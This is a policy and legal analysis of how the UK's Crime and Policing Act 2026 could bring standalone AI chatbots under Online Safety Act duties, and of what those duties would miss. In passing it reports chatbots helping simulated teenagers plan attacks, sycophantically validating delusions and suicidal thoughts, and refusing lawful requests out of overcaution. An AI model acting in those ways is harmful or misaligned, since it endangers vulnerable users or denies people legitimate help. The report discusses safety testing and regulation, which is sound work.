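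Kidron's support had fallen by 88 votes since March, while the government's had fallen by only 27. Every large group gave her fewer votes, and the biggest drop was among Conservatives, from 79 to 46. No Conservative voted against her, and 123 of them had voted 24 minutes earlier in the previous division, on banning Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The result reflects who stayed to vote more than peers changing their minds. Seven more votes for Kidron would have kept her amendments alive, although MPs could have rejected them again.

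### What the final Act contains

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does not contain Kidron's offence. Section 248 contains the power to amend the Online Safety Act, and section 249 contains the duty to report on progress. Section 250 applies to offences in general. It makes a company guilty of an offence if one of its senior managers commits it while acting within their authority, but it does not make supplying a chatbot a crime.

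Some legal commentary is out of date. *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), a note by the law firm RPC dated 11 June, described the offence as a proposed amendment that peers had approved in March and that would now go to the Commons. Peers had abandoned the amendment eight weeks before the note's date, and the bill had been law for six weeks. RPC correctly told developers that they faced no immediate risk. A company reading the note today does not need to prepare for criminal liability under Amendment 422D.

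Narrower offences target people who make AI tools for particular kinds of abuse. One covers models optimised to create child sexual abuse images. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, told peers that the bill would also criminalise making, adapting or supplying "nudification" tools. Neither offence is aimed at a general chatbot that gives someone dangerous advice.

The government also relied on the future chatbot duties when it rejected another offence that peers had voted for, possessing a nudification tool. Levitt argued that the offence was unnecessary, partly because people usually use these tools online and do not possess them in the legal sense. She also argued that chatbot providers would have to stop their services from making nudified images once chatbots came within the Online Safety Act. The government described the result as an "effective ban" on nudification tools, but the part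 that depends on standalone chatbot providers cannot apply until ministers make regulations.

### The objection to letting ministers rewrite an Act

Lawyers call a power to change an Act of Parliament by regulations a Henry VIII power, because that king could give his proclamations the force of law. These powers are common for small changes, such as updating a list. Critics objected that section 216A allows regulations to change almost every provision of a long and contested Act.

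Kidron complained that one person in one department could now change what Parliament had settled over eight years of debate. Lord Davies of Gower, who disliked both proposals, called the power "the Henry VIII power to end all Henry VIII powers". Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* quotes Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex and adviser to the Online Safety Act Network, who thought the proposed changes could add the equivalent of a third of the Act. Her estimate seems to include the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill's separate power over children's internet access.

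The practical worry is that Parliament checks regulations less thoroughly than bills. MPs and peers can change a bill line by line, but can only accept or reject regulations, and they rarely reject them. Lord Russell of Liverpool, a crossbencher who had served on the Lords committee that examines regulations, called the quality of much of this legislation "lamentable". He said departments very often failed to explain what their regulations were for or to assess their effects. The committee had considered several sets of regulations under the Online Safety Act in the previous year, and none had impressed him much.

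MPs had even less opportunity than peers to examine the power. The government tabled it after the bill had finished all its main stages in the Commons. As England and Fox explained, MPs could consider it only when the bill came back from the Lords, in a debate with a strict time limit. If time ran out, amendments from backbenchers and opposition parties would usually fall without a vote.

England and Fox also pointed out that the government was acting against its own stated principles. Its guidance is that important legal changes should normally be made in an Act, and the Attorney General, Lord Hermer, who was one of the Labour peers who voted for Amendment 429B, had argued in 2024 that governments had come to rely too much on delegated powers.

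They also gave ministers a practical reason to be cautious. Courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can strike down regulations that go beyond the minister's power or breach human rights. If the main duties for chatbots are in regulations, a company can challenge them in court, and even the threat of a case could delay them. The government chose this route partly for speed, so a long legal dispute would defeat part of its purpose.

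### The committee on delegated powers

The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee examines bills for powers like this one. Its *33rd Report* (2025) dealt with the Crime and Policing Bill, but it came out on 16 September 2025, more than five months before the government tabled the AI power, so it cannot count as approval or criticism of section 216A.

The committee later had a chance to look at the power, when Hanson and Levitt copied their letter of 2 March 2026 to its chair, Baroness Ramsey of Wall Heath, and attached the government's justification. But peers voted on the amendment just 16 days after that letter. No committee report on the power itself had been found by 6 December 2026.

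England and Fox relied instead on what the committee had said about similar powers. The committee has repeatedly held that a Henry VIII power needs a clear and compelling justification. In an earlier report on a marriage registration bill, it criticised a power for being far wider than the policy required. That criticism fits section 216A quite well, because the government said it was mainly concerned about chatbots but took a power over any internet service that can generate content with AI, and over some that cannot.

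### How the government replied

Hanson accepted that Parliament should examine the regulations carefully, but argued that ministers needed "breathing space" to consult and get the details right. He reminded peers that they could reject the resulting regulations.

As one condition of supporting the power, Clement-Jones had asked for something equivalent to the "super-affirmative" procedure for all important policy choices. Under that procedure, a minister typically has to show Parliament a proposal, allow time for comments and consider them before asking for a final vote. This would have let peers and MPs influence the text while ministers could still change it.

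The government did not put that procedure in the Act, but on 16 April Hanson promised that ministers would share draft regulations with the relevant select committees in both Houses, opposition spokespeople and Kidron before formally presenting them to Parliament. If ministers keep the promise, it could work much like the procedure. But it sets no minimum period for comments and does not require ministers to respond to them, and a different department has since taken over online safety.

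The government's case for using regulations also looked weaker beside its other amendments. On the same day, Levitt asked peers to add a duty to the Online Safety Act covering intimate images shared without consent. User-to-user providers would have to take down a reported image within 48 hours, and the amendment specified what a report had to contain. Ministers could write a duty directly into the Act when they had decided what it should be, but they had not yet decided what chatbot providers should have to do.

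That is a reason to consult first, as the government said, but it does not explain why the power had to be so broad. Parliament could have given ministers the power to apply the illegal content duties to chatbots' private replies, and to adapt those duties where necessary, without letting them amend nearly everything else in the Act. The government wanted to avoid leaving something out, so it persuaded Parliament to trust ministers with the broader power before they had settled the policy.

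### The progress report

Section 249 was the government's concession to peers who feared that ministers would take the power and then do nothing. It requires the Secretary of State to report to Parliament by 31 December 2026 on progress towards making the regulations. The duty no longer applies if ministers lay draft regulations before that date.

The two-sentence section does not specify what the report must contain. Hanson told peers the report would describe the government's work to develop the regulations, but a minister could comply without giving a timetable or naming the services that would be covered. The section also does not require a second report if the first shows little progress.

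Laying any draft regulations under section 216A would remove the duty, even if the draft dealt with a minor matter and left out the duties on illegal content.

Kidron dismissed the idea as a report on what ministers "have or have not done". According to Parallel Parliament, Clement-Jones wanted "immediate ex ante risk assessments", done before a chatbot's release, rather than "delayed reports". Section 249 does at least require ministers to account for themselves in public by a fixed date, even if they have not used the power.

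### Where things stood in early December 2026

By 6 December 2026, no consultation on regulations under section 216A, no draft regulations and no progress report had been found. The report was due by 31 December. Officials may have been drafting the regulations in private, but the legal position of standalone chatbots was still the same as before the February announcement.

The government's consultation on children's wellbeing online, which ran until 26 May, included possible new obligations for AI chatbots, according to Inside Privacy's *UK Government Launches Consultation on Children's Online Experiences*. The plans for sexual chatbots that followed rely on section 214A rather than section 216A. Ministers could still use the responses as evidence when they write regulations under section 216A, but a consultation about what is suitable for children does not settle how a provider should deal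 with illegal replies to adults.

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport now appears to be responsible. It is the lead publisher of the *Fact sheet* (DCMS, 2026) on the new rules for children, with the technology department as co-publisher. Its Secretary of State, Lisa Nandy, presented the government's next steps on online safety to the Commons on 8 September.

Nandy's statement that day, as Hansard records it, was about stopping children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images. She thought the changes Apple and Google had offered to make to their devices did not go far enough. She promised a new law requiring major technology platforms to build protections into devices, and said apps used by children would have to stop them from accessing or sharing nudity. She did not mention chatbots or section 216A.

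Her promise of a new law also affects the argument about how chatbots should have been regulated. In March the government justified the power partly by saying it did not want to wait for another suitable bill. Six months later it was planning another online safety bill. It could not have been sure in March that one would follow, and the new bill has no published date. But if ministers still have not made the regulations when the bill reaches Parliament, Parliament could write the chatbot duties into it.

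### What still has to happen

Several steps remain before Ofcom can penalise the provider of a standalone chatbot for failing to deal with illegal replies:

1. The government consults on the regulations. Section 216A does not require this, but ministers told Parliament they would do it.
2. Officials write a draft, and ministers share it with the committees, the opposition and Kidron, as Hanson promised.
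3. The Secretary of State lays the draft before Parliament, and both Houses vote to approve it.
4. The Secretary of State signs the regulations, which set the date or dates on which they take effect.
5. Ofcom consults on and writes guidance and codes of practice for the new duties. The codes go to the Secretary of State and then to Parliament.
6. Providers assess the risks of their services, and the duties become enforceable.

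The parliamentary votes probably won't delay the regulations much. England and Fox say regulations of this kind typically become law within weeks of ministers presenting a draft.

Ofcom's work could take much longer. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, but Ofcom could not enforce the original illegal content duties until March 2025, almost 17 months later. If ministers made the chatbot regulations in April 2027 and Ofcom needed the same time, it could start enforcing the chatbot duties in about September 2028.

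The process might be quicker this time, because Ofcom could adapt its existing codes on illegal content. Ofcom is used to revising them, and the draft amendments that DCMS published in November had reached the Secretary of State by the route that chatbot codes would probably take. Ministers could also write the regulations so that some duties begin before Ofcom finishes its codes. Providers would then have to decide for themselves what counts as a proportionate system for preventing illegal replies, and Ofcom might find it harder to show that they had chosen badly.

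Enforceable duties may also take time to make a difference. On 3 November the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard from Kidron and Woods for its inquiry into how the Online Safety Act is working. Its chair, Baroness Keeley, began with a recent Ofcom report showing that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the duties to protect them came into force.

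## What illegal content duties would require of a chatbot provider

Providers of standalone chatbots will not know exactly what they have to do until ministers make regulations under section 216A, so the existing Act is the best guide for now. The regulations can give chatbot providers the illegal content duties of social networks (sections 9 and 10), those of search engines (sections 26 and 27), or duties "corresponding or similar" to either. Any account of how these sections would apply to a chatbot is therefore a projection, and ministers would probably change the wording in several places because it fits chatbots so badly.

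### Assessing the risk

Under section 9 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a social network must assess, separately for each kind of priority illegal content, how likely its users are to encounter it. It must also assess how likely people are to use the service to commit or facilitate a priority offence. It must consider who its users are, which features add to the risk, how severe the harm could be and how its business model affects these risks. Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) illustrates this assessment of likelihood with livestreaming: a provider should recognise that people may use it to create child abuse material, even if it cannot identify a particular stream used that way.

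A chatbot provider could assess much of its risk by testing the model before release. For each offence, testers would write many requests, some blunt and some disguised as fiction or research, and count how often the model gave an illegal reply or helped with a crime. Even a low failure rate can matter, because a chatbot that answers five million messages a day and gives an illegal reply to one in 100,000 would give 50 a day.

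The provider would also have to consider features around the model. A chatbot that can edit photographs has risks that a text-only one does not, and one that remembers earlier conversations may be easier to lead into dangerous conversations over several weeks. The business model could matter too, because an app that charges for explicit role-play loses money if its filters are strict.

A tester without legal authority could commit an offence by checking whether a chatbot will generate child abuse images, because if it does, the tester has made an illegal image. A provider might have to test whether the model refuses the request, or whether a filter stops it, without letting the model finish the image.

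Section 9 also requires a new assessment before any significant change to the service's design or operation. Launching group video calls might count for a social network, and a new model would surely count for a chatbot, since it can change every answer. A small edit to the chatbot's standing instructions is harder to classify. One added sentence could make the chatbot discuss weapons much more readily, but a provider might edit its instructions every week. Ofcom would probably have to give guidance on such edits.

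### Preventing illegal replies

To keep users away from priority illegal content, a social network mostly has to deal with material that someone else has already made: it compares uploads with databases of known illegal images, looks for suspicious posts, employs moderators and blocks accounts. A chatbot provider can intervene earlier, because its own service makes the content. It could:

- remove illegal material from the training data, and train the model to decline dangerous requests;
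- add standing instructions about what the chatbot must not do;
- run a filter on prompts, which checks a user's message before the model answers it;
- run a filter on replies, which checks the model's answer before the user sees it; and
- warn, restrict or suspend users who keep trying to get illegal content.

Each method has drawbacks, so a careful provider would probably use several together. A prompt filter can block an obvious request but may let through one that sounds innocent. A reply filter can check the reply itself, but it delays text that many chatbots would otherwise display as the model writes it. Training changes the model's behaviour more deeply, but it takes longer and can make the model refuse harmless requests.

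Not every provider could use all of these measures. A small company that rents the model behind its companion app from a larger company cannot retrain it, but can change the model's instructions, add filters or switch to another model. Section 10 partly allows for this by requiring only proportionate measures, but a small provider with a dangerous product could not rely on its size alone to justify doing less.

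The same section requires providers to take measures against people using the service to commit or facilitate priority offences. A social network might limit how many strangers a new account can message, while a chatbot provider might limit how many near-identical letters a new account can generate or require more checks before the chatbot can send messages itself.

The search duties are worded less strictly. Section 27 requires a search provider to use proportionate systems designed to "minimise the risk" of people encountering priority illegal content in search results, whereas section 10 refers to preventing such encounters. The practical difference may be small, since both sections require only proportionate measures. A duty to minimise the risk would better match what a chatbot provider can achieve, because nobody can guarantee that a language model will never produce an illegal sentence.

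### Dealing with an illegal reply the provider knows about

A social network's main duty for illegal content is to take it down swiftly. According to Wiggin, Ofcom's 2024 letter to AI companies recommended, among other things, having a moderation function that can do this.

Removing a chatbot's reply after the user has read it achieves little, though illegal images are worth removing from the user's saved conversations. The model generates each answer afresh, so it can still produce a similar reply for someone else.

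When a chatbot produces illegal content, the useful response is to fix the cause. A provider might block a particular kind of prompt the same day, test whether other wordings get around the block, and retrain the model later. Section 10 partly covers this by requiring providers to manage the risks found in their risk assessments, but the takedown duty concerns content that already exists.

The wording of section 27 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* suits chatbots better because it covers future encounters with illegal content. Search providers must minimise the risk of people encountering illegal content that the provider knows about, even if it is not on the priority list. Ministers could write a similar duty for chatbots, requiring a provider that learns of an illegal reply to reduce the chance of the model repeating it.

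### Terms, complaints and records

The remaining duties are more administrative, and most would transfer easily to chatbots. The table shows how a social network can meet them, alongside a plausible equivalent for a chatbot.

| Duty | Social network | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Explain how the service protects people from illegal content, with separate provisions on terrorism, CSEA content and other priority content | Explain the same for the model's replies, and what happens to users who seek illegal content |
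| Information about detection technology | Explain what software looks for illegal posts, when and how | Explain what the filters check, and when |
| Reporting | Put a "report" button on posts | Put one on replies, and provide a form for people who do not use the chatbot |
| Complaints | Consider appeals over deleted posts and suspended accounts | Consider appeals over suspended accounts, and perhaps over refused requests |
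| Free expression and privacy | Have particular regard to both when choosing safety measures | Do the same when deciding what the model refuses and which chats staff can read |
| Records and review | Keep a written risk assessment and a record of safety measures, and review compliance after significant changes | Keep test results for each version of the model, with a record of its filters and later fixes |

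A reporting form for people who do not use the chatbot would be important. Section 20 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires services to let non-users report content if they are its subject, or if they are a parent of a child who uses the service or appears in the content. A woman whose colleague has used a chatbot to undress her in a photograph may never see the conversation. She might only be able to tell the provider that someone showed her the picture, and the provider would then have to work out whether its chatbot had made it.

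The existing complaints procedure might not cover refusals. It covers content the provider has taken down and restrictions it has placed on a user for content it considers illegal. If a crime writer asks for a scene about a poisoning and the chatbot refuses, there was never a scene for the provider to take down. Unless the regulations dealt with this, the writer might have no right to complain that the filter was too strict.

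### How a provider judges whether content is illegal

All these duties require a provider to judge whether content is illegal. Under section 192 of the Act, the test is whether the provider has reasonable grounds to infer an offence, including the required state of mind. It decides this using the relevant information reasonably available to it, which depends partly on its size and on whether people or software make the judgement.

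How confident a provider must be that content is illegal has been disputed from the start. Ofcom's *Volume 3 transparency trust and other guidance*, from December 2024, describes the responses to its draft. The Online Safety Act Network thought Ofcom had effectively set a criminal standard and wanted the balance of probabilities instead. Google argued that a provider should infer that content is illegal only if it could reasonably infer that a court would too. Ofcom accepted neither view. It considers the threshold new and lower than the criminal one, but says it has no power to drop any element of an offence.

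For content from a bot, the relevant state of mind is that of whoever controls the bot, because, as Ofcom explains, bots "are not alive, so cannot commit offences". A company's own chatbot is controlled by the company. Ofcom's general guidance describes a bot as software programmed to do a specific or predefined task, such as posting weather forecasts or replying to customers out of hours. That description does not fit a language model well, and the model's provider has rarely intended a particular reply.

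The difficulty varies with the offence, because some offences require intent and others require only recklessness. Ofcom explains that under the law of England, Wales and Northern Ireland, recklessness usually means recognising a risk and going ahead anyway. Its example is a false or misleading statement about a financial promotion. If a company's own tests had shown its chatbot inventing investment returns, and the company released it without fixing the problem, a false reply about an investment might count as reckless. This argument is untried. It could also make recklessness easier to establish against companies that test their models more thoroughly, because they would have recognised more risks.

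Providers can often avoid having to decide whether content is illegal. Ofcom accepts that they do not have to if their own terms prohibit a wider range of content and they apply those terms properly. For example, a chatbot company could train its model never to encourage suicide, and would then not need to consider whether anyone had intended a particular reply.

*The Bypass Strategy* (2024) argues that the Act and Ofcom's guidance give platforms an incentive to write rules broader than the criminal law so that they do not have to assess intent and defences. The incentive may be even stronger for chatbots, because refusing is easy and few people will hear about it. A history student asking about terrorist propaganda could get a refusal because the provider found it easier to block the whole subject.

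But broad terms do not remove the problem for Ofcom. If a company's terms were too narrow, or it failed to apply them, Ofcom would still have to show that the company had breached a duty. If that duty concerned illegal content, Ofcom would again face the question of intent.

### Example: a sexualised image of a real child

If a user uploads a photograph of a neighbour's child and asks a chatbot for a sexualised version, the case is one of the clearest under the Act because the provider does not have to consider anyone's intent. Simmons & Simmons confirm that Ofcom treats AI-generated sexualised images of children as child sexual abuse material.

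The provider would aim to prevent the chatbot from creating a sexual image of a child. A prompt filter could recognise the combination of a child's photograph and a sexual request, and the model should refuse if the filter missed it. If the model generated the image anyway, an output filter could block it before the user saw it. A database of known abuse images would not help much because the image would be new, so the provider would need software that can recognise abuse in previously unseen images.

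Even if every safeguard worked, the provider would know that someone had asked for an abuse image. Ofcom's guidance leaves out attempted offences because Ofcom was not aware of any way an attempt could take place online. A person who tries to get an abuse image from a chatbot and is refused may be such a case, so Ofcom may need to review the guidance if chatbots come within the Act. In any case, the duty about people using a service to commit offences would give the provider a reason to act against the account.

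If the picture reached the user, the provider would also have to remove any stored copy and find out why its safeguards had failed. Regulations could require it to report the picture to the authorities. If the child's parents learned what had happened, they could use the reporting procedure too.

### Example: a conversation that seems to be planning an attack

Suppose a user writes angrily about a religious group, asks when its local centre is busiest and then asks about weapons. Each reply could be legal on its own. The centre may publish its opening hours on its website, and many people ask about knives for cooking.

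Under Ofcom's guidance, the relevant person is not always the one who posted the content. Someone can commit the offence of collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist by viewing it, so the guidance seems to let a provider consider the user's suspicious intentions. But if a bot generated the content, section 192 applies its test to whoever controls the bot. Read literally, this would make the provider consider the company's innocent state of mind and ignore the user's. Ministers can amend this provision, and the example suggests they should.

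The duty about facilitating priority offences suits chatbots better. Ofcom notes that content can facilitate an offence without being illegal itself, as when an adult talks to a child online in preparation for an offence they have not yet committed. When content is not illegal, a provider should consider whether it facilitates an offence and whether the design of its service addresses that risk. A chatbot provider could train its model to consider the whole conversation and stop giving practical help once the pattern became worrying. It could also have trained staff review the conversation, and suspend the account.

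The Act would not necessarily require the provider to call the police. According to Ofcom's guidance, CSEA content is the only illegal content that providers must report to law enforcement, although some choose to report more. A chatbot company might well decide to report a credible threat to life.

Detection would produce many false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has ten million conversations a day, ten of which are with people planning attacks. Software that flagged nine of those ten, and wrongly flagged one in a thousand innocent conversations, would flag about 10,000 innocent conversations a day. Fewer than one in a thousand flagged conversations would involve someone planning an attack. If the provider suspended every flagged account, it would mostly punish innocent users, such as novelists, worried parents and people with a dark sense of humour. If staff reviewed every flagged conversation,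 they would read thousands of innocent people's private conversations every day.

Refusing practical help is a milder response, because a mistaken refusal only deprives an innocent user of an answer. Outsiders can also test whether a chatbot refuses.

### Tests of whether chatbots help

The tests that Baroness Kidron described to the House of Lords came from a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, published on 11 March 2026. The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026) reports that the Center's researchers, working with CNN, pretended to be boys of 13 living in Ireland or the United States. They tried ten chatbots, among them ChatGPT, Perplexity, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Google Gemini.

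Researchers signalled an interest in violence to ten chatbots and asked for help. They based their scenarios on real kinds of attack in the US and the EU, including school shootings and knife attacks, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their responses.

The results varied considerably between products. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that the study covered more than 700 responses, that Perplexity and Meta AI helped in almost every exchange, and that Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases. The study included Replika, the companion app that lawyers say falls outside the Act.

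These results are alarming, partly because the researchers had given the chatbots fairly clear reasons to refuse. The accounts belonged to supposed 13-year-olds who had shown an interest in violence. Two of the chatbots gave no help in most of their responses, so a provider would find it hard to argue that refusing is technically impossible.

The Center counted assistance, which can include lawful information, and the researchers were not really planning attacks, so the numbers do not measure how often chatbots break UK law. They also do not show how often ordinary users ask for such help. The study is more relevant to the duty about facilitating offences than to the duties about illegal content. Several of the companies have released newer models since March, so its rankings may no longer be accurate.

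A provider's own tests would need to include longer conversations, because a chatbot could pass a test of single questions and still agree with a user's grievances for weeks. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, dpsorg cites studies in which safeguards broke down as conversations went on, and notes that chatbots are more often sycophantic, or too ready to agree with the user, in these cases. Its benchmark builds on the Center's study but tests how chatbots respond to someone who is becoming radicalised, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly looked at people deliberately creating extremist content.

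### Whether the duties make sense without an audience

Rei-Anderson's main objection, that the Act's duties assume content spreads from person to person, applies to only the part of the section 9 risk assessment about how widely content may spread. The other parts, such as the risk from particular features and the severity of the harm, all make sense for a chatbot. The central duty in section 10 is to prevent "individuals" from encountering priority illegal content. That would cover one person reading a chatbot's reply, provided that the regulations change the definition of illegal content to include private replies.

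The objection is weaker still for the search duties. Rei-Anderson describes their wording as similar, but section 26 does not mention dissemination. People usually use search engines alone too, and Parliament still gave search providers duties about what users might find.

Ministers also do not have to copy this wording, because the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows "corresponding or similar" duties. Regulations could replace the reference to dissemination with one to how often a model gives illegal replies and how easily users can get around its safeguards. The regulations could also specify that "algorithms" includes language models, which would settle Rei-Anderson's doubt.

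Part of the objection still holds. Rei-Anderson also pointed out that chatbots' responses are unpredictable and may not suit the methods that social networks use to assess risk. Ofcom's enforcement gives little help, because by February 2026 it had concentrated on easier cases such as suicide forums and pornography sites with weak age checks. Even for Facebook, it was not clear what would count as adequate compliance. A chatbot provider would have to choose an acceptable failure rate with almost no decided cases to guide it.

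### Whether providers have to look for illegal content

Lawyers and campaigners have also disagreed about how far the Act requires providers to search for illegal content before anyone complains. The duty to "prevent" people from encountering priority content suggests that waiting for complaints is not enough. But section 10 also requires providers to take content down once they learn of it, and its reference to "any" proactive technology a provider uses suggests that such technology is not always compulsory.

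Ofcom's initial recommendations in December 2024 included matching images against databases of known material, but not using proactive technology to detect suspected illegal content. Ofcom expected providers to make the more complex judgements mostly in response to complaints.

In *Ofcom's Illegal Content Judgements Guidance*, Lorna Woods, the Essex law professor, had criticised the draft guidance for starting too late. She objected to its focus on identifying criminal conduct and questioned how it fitted with "safety by design". She argued that because the Act regulates systems, providers must think about illegality before items of content "have come into being". Her argument was about social networks, but it describes a chatbot provider's position almost exactly. It also offers another answer to Rei-Anderson, because a duty about the design of a system can apply without an audience.

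Ofcom moved some way towards that approach in November 2026. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, a statement by the online safety minister, set out amendments to four codes and a new code on proactive technology. The changes recommend that relevant providers:

- use technology to detect child abuse images that nobody has previously identified;
- match content against databases of known child abuse images, including on pornography sites that host users' content, and of known terrorist material;
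- ban users who generate, share or upload CSEA content; and
- use highly effective age checks to find the accounts that need protection from grooming, if they do not protect every account.

The codes apply to user-to-user and search services, so they place no duties on standalone chatbots. They are not yet in force for those services either. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues the codes. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, expects them to take effect in February 2027.

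The government's announcements differ on whether the measures are compulsory. In the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026), ministers called the measures "new laws" and said that sites "must" use the technology. Murray more accurately called them recommendations in a statement to Parliament. A provider can use other measures that meet its duties, but under section 23 it must record which recommendations it has not followed and how its alternative complies. This flexibility would be useful for chatbots, since a company might find a better safeguard before Ofcom could add it to a code.

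The changes suggest what a chatbot code might contain. Banning users who "generate" abuse content and detecting previously unknown images would both apply directly to chatbots. For an image generator, detection would probably be more useful than matching against known images, because generators make new pictures. Digital Watch's *UK regulator updates online safety guidance on AI-generated intimate imagery* describes an earlier proposal to use matching against intimate images, including deepfakes. Matching recognises repeated uploads, so it could stop a fake picture from spreading across social networks but would do little to stop a chatbot from making the first copy.

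Illegal text would be harder to detect. Ofcom dropped a proposal for platforms to detect fraud automatically because, as Martin reports, it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting child abuse images. It plans to consult in spring 2027 on using proactive technology against other harms. A first chatbot code might therefore recommend detection software for images and rely on testing and training the model for written replies. That division would be sensible because a developer can train a model not to write fraudulent sales pitches even if no software can reliably recognise them on a social network.

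### Whether providers would have to monitor private chats

Rei-Anderson feared that providers might meet their duties by monitoring individual conversations. Some users would stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought an employee was reading, and a person considering suicide might lose the one place where they felt able to mention it.

The existing duties give privacy some protection. Providers must have particular regard to privacy law when they choose safety measures, and Ofcom's guidance limits them to the personal data they need to judge content. But the duty to have "particular regard" does not forbid monitoring, and a company worried about a large fine may decide it needs a lot of data.

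Unlike an encrypted messaging service, a chatbot provider's software normally has to process what the user types in order to answer. An automatic filter can therefore check a reply without breaking encryption, then discard the result. The serious loss of privacy comes when the provider keeps a record, builds a profile of the user or passes the conversation to staff.

The two examples would therefore require different amounts of monitoring. A provider could often stop an illegal image by checking just the request and the picture. To recognise an attack plan, it might have to analyse a long conversation, possibly over several days, and then have someone read it. A strict duty to identify users planning crimes might require that sort of surveillance, but a general duty to prevent illegal replies might not.

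Ofcom's November codes avoid part of this problem for social networks by recommending proactive detection of new abuse images only in content that people share publicly. For private messages, Ofcom would have to use a separate power in section 121 of the Act to issue a notice requiring a company to use accredited technology. The accuracy standards for such technology came into force only in September, and Martin reports that Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool by mid-November.

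Regulations would have to specify whether a conversation with a chatbot is private in this sense. If it is, and ministers keep the same limits, a code could not recommend this kind of detection for most of what a standalone chatbot does. If it is not private, people would have less protection when they confide in a chatbot than when they write to a friend. Ministers could instead treat the two sides of the conversation differently, requiring the provider to check what its own model writes, since that is the company's product, but keeping the stronger limits on analysing what the user writes.

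Under Ofcom's approach to encrypted groups, a platform can judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that a British police report supports, without reading the messages. The provider of a companion site could similarly check a character's name, picture and instructions, and remove a character that someone had plainly designed for illegal role-play, without looking at anyone's chats. Ofcom admits that even its approach to groups "may interfere significantly with users' privacy", because people can lose access to a group without having done anything wrong.

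## What the duties would miss and which other laws apply

Section 216A covers only illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services for priority offences. Much of what parents and clinicians fear from chatbots is lawful. A chatbot can praise a woman with anorexia for skipping dinner, or confirm a man's delusion that his neighbours are spying on him, without anyone committing a crime. Even if ministers used the power in full, the provider would have no duty to prevent either reply.

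### Where the criminal law stops

Some of the worst replies come close to a crime. Encouraging suicide is an offence, and the Online Safety Act created another for encouraging serious self-harm. Both require intent, which is hard to establish when a model wrote the reply. In England, self-harm counts as "serious" only if it amounts to grievous bodily harm, so a reply encouraging a few shallow cuts would probably not be covered.

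No specific offence covers encouraging an **eating disorder**. Prolonged starvation can cause serious injury, so a person who deliberately coached someone to starve might commit the self-harm offence. The case is much weaker when a chatbot supplies a meal plan with dangerously little food at a user's request, because nobody meant to injure the user.

The Act puts encouragement of eating disorders in the top tier of harms to children. In July 2026 DSIT, the technology department, wrote that most of the chatbots children use most were already in scope and had to act on such content. DSIT is probably right about which services are in scope but overstates the protection, because the existing duties largely miss chatbots' private replies. Adults with eating disorders have even less protection from standalone chatbots.

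**Emotional dependence** fits criminal offences less closely. The nearest offence is controlling or coercive behaviour, which can cover a partner who isolates someone from friends and makes them feel guilty for leaving. A companion app can send messages very similar to such a partner's, but the offence requires two people in an intimate or family relationship.

Dependence is also hard to detect by checking messages one at a time. If a child asks a chatbot to settle every quarrel with friends, each answer may be sensible, but the child may still stop talking to those friends.

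**Reinforcing a delusion** is not a crime either. Researchers at Stanford ran tens of thousands of tests on commercial chatbots and analysed the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. They found that chatbots can encourage delusional thinking and often make grandiose claims about the user. A common delusion was that the chatbot was sentient. The logs show how this can happen but not how often, because all 19 people came forward after something had gone wrong.

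The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (2026), an informal group of MPs and peers, heard similar evidence from Dame Til Wykes, a clinical psychologist. She said that generative AI systems collude with delusions and validate suicidal thoughts. Models told to behave like a therapist did so only about 45% of the time, which was no better than generic chatbots and sometimes worse.

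The criminal law might become relevant if the man who suspects his neighbours starts planning to attack them. If he asked the chatbot for help, he could be using it to facilitate an offence. Section 216A can cover this if the offence is on the priority list. The chatbot's earlier months of agreeing with his suspicions would still be lawful.

**Sexual role-play between a chatbot and a child** is the most surprising omission. An adult who sends sexual messages to a child under 16 for sexual gratification commits an offence, but a chatbot is not an adult, and the company behind it is usually motivated by money. Explicit role-play with a 13-year-old may therefore not be illegal content if it involves only words. The pornography rules in Part 5 of the Act also exclude text, so the provider of a text-only companion app may have no duty to check the user's age.

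The result would be different if the chatbot generated a sexual image of the child, or if an adult used it to write grooming messages to a child, because that adult would be using an AI service to facilitate a priority offence.

### What Ofcom found about chatbot use

Ofcom published research on 24 November 2026. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September, according to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article by the Irish online-safety group Children of the Digital Age. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* adds figures for adults and for daily use.

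| Finding | Share | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Used a chatbot in the last six months | 81% | Children (the age range is disputed) |
| Use chatbots | 64% | Adults |
| Use chatbots daily | 35% | Children who use them |
| Have used them for schoolwork or homework | 53% | Children who use them |
| Have used them for company or someone to talk to | 9% | Children who use them |

Children of the Digital Age gives the 81% figure for internet users aged 8 to 17, while Telecompaper gives it for those aged 11 to 17. The headline of Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) gives no age range. If the figure covers ages 8 to 17, about 7% of children online had used a chatbot for company. If it covers only the older children, the overall share is probably lower, since younger children are likely to use chatbots less.

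Ofcom also reported that adults were turning to chatbots for companionship. The government's plans for breaks and age limits would not protect them.

A survey like this measures what children say they do and cannot show that chatbots harmed them. Even if the 9% were lonelier than other children, a single survey could not show whether chatbots had made them lonely or lonely children were more likely to try one. The figure may also miss children who ask a chatbot for advice about a bullying friend but don't think of that as company. It may include others who are at no risk, such as a child who enjoys a fictional character for an afternoon and then forgets it.

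The headline figures also count every kind of chatbot together. They do not reveal how many children use the ones outside the Act.

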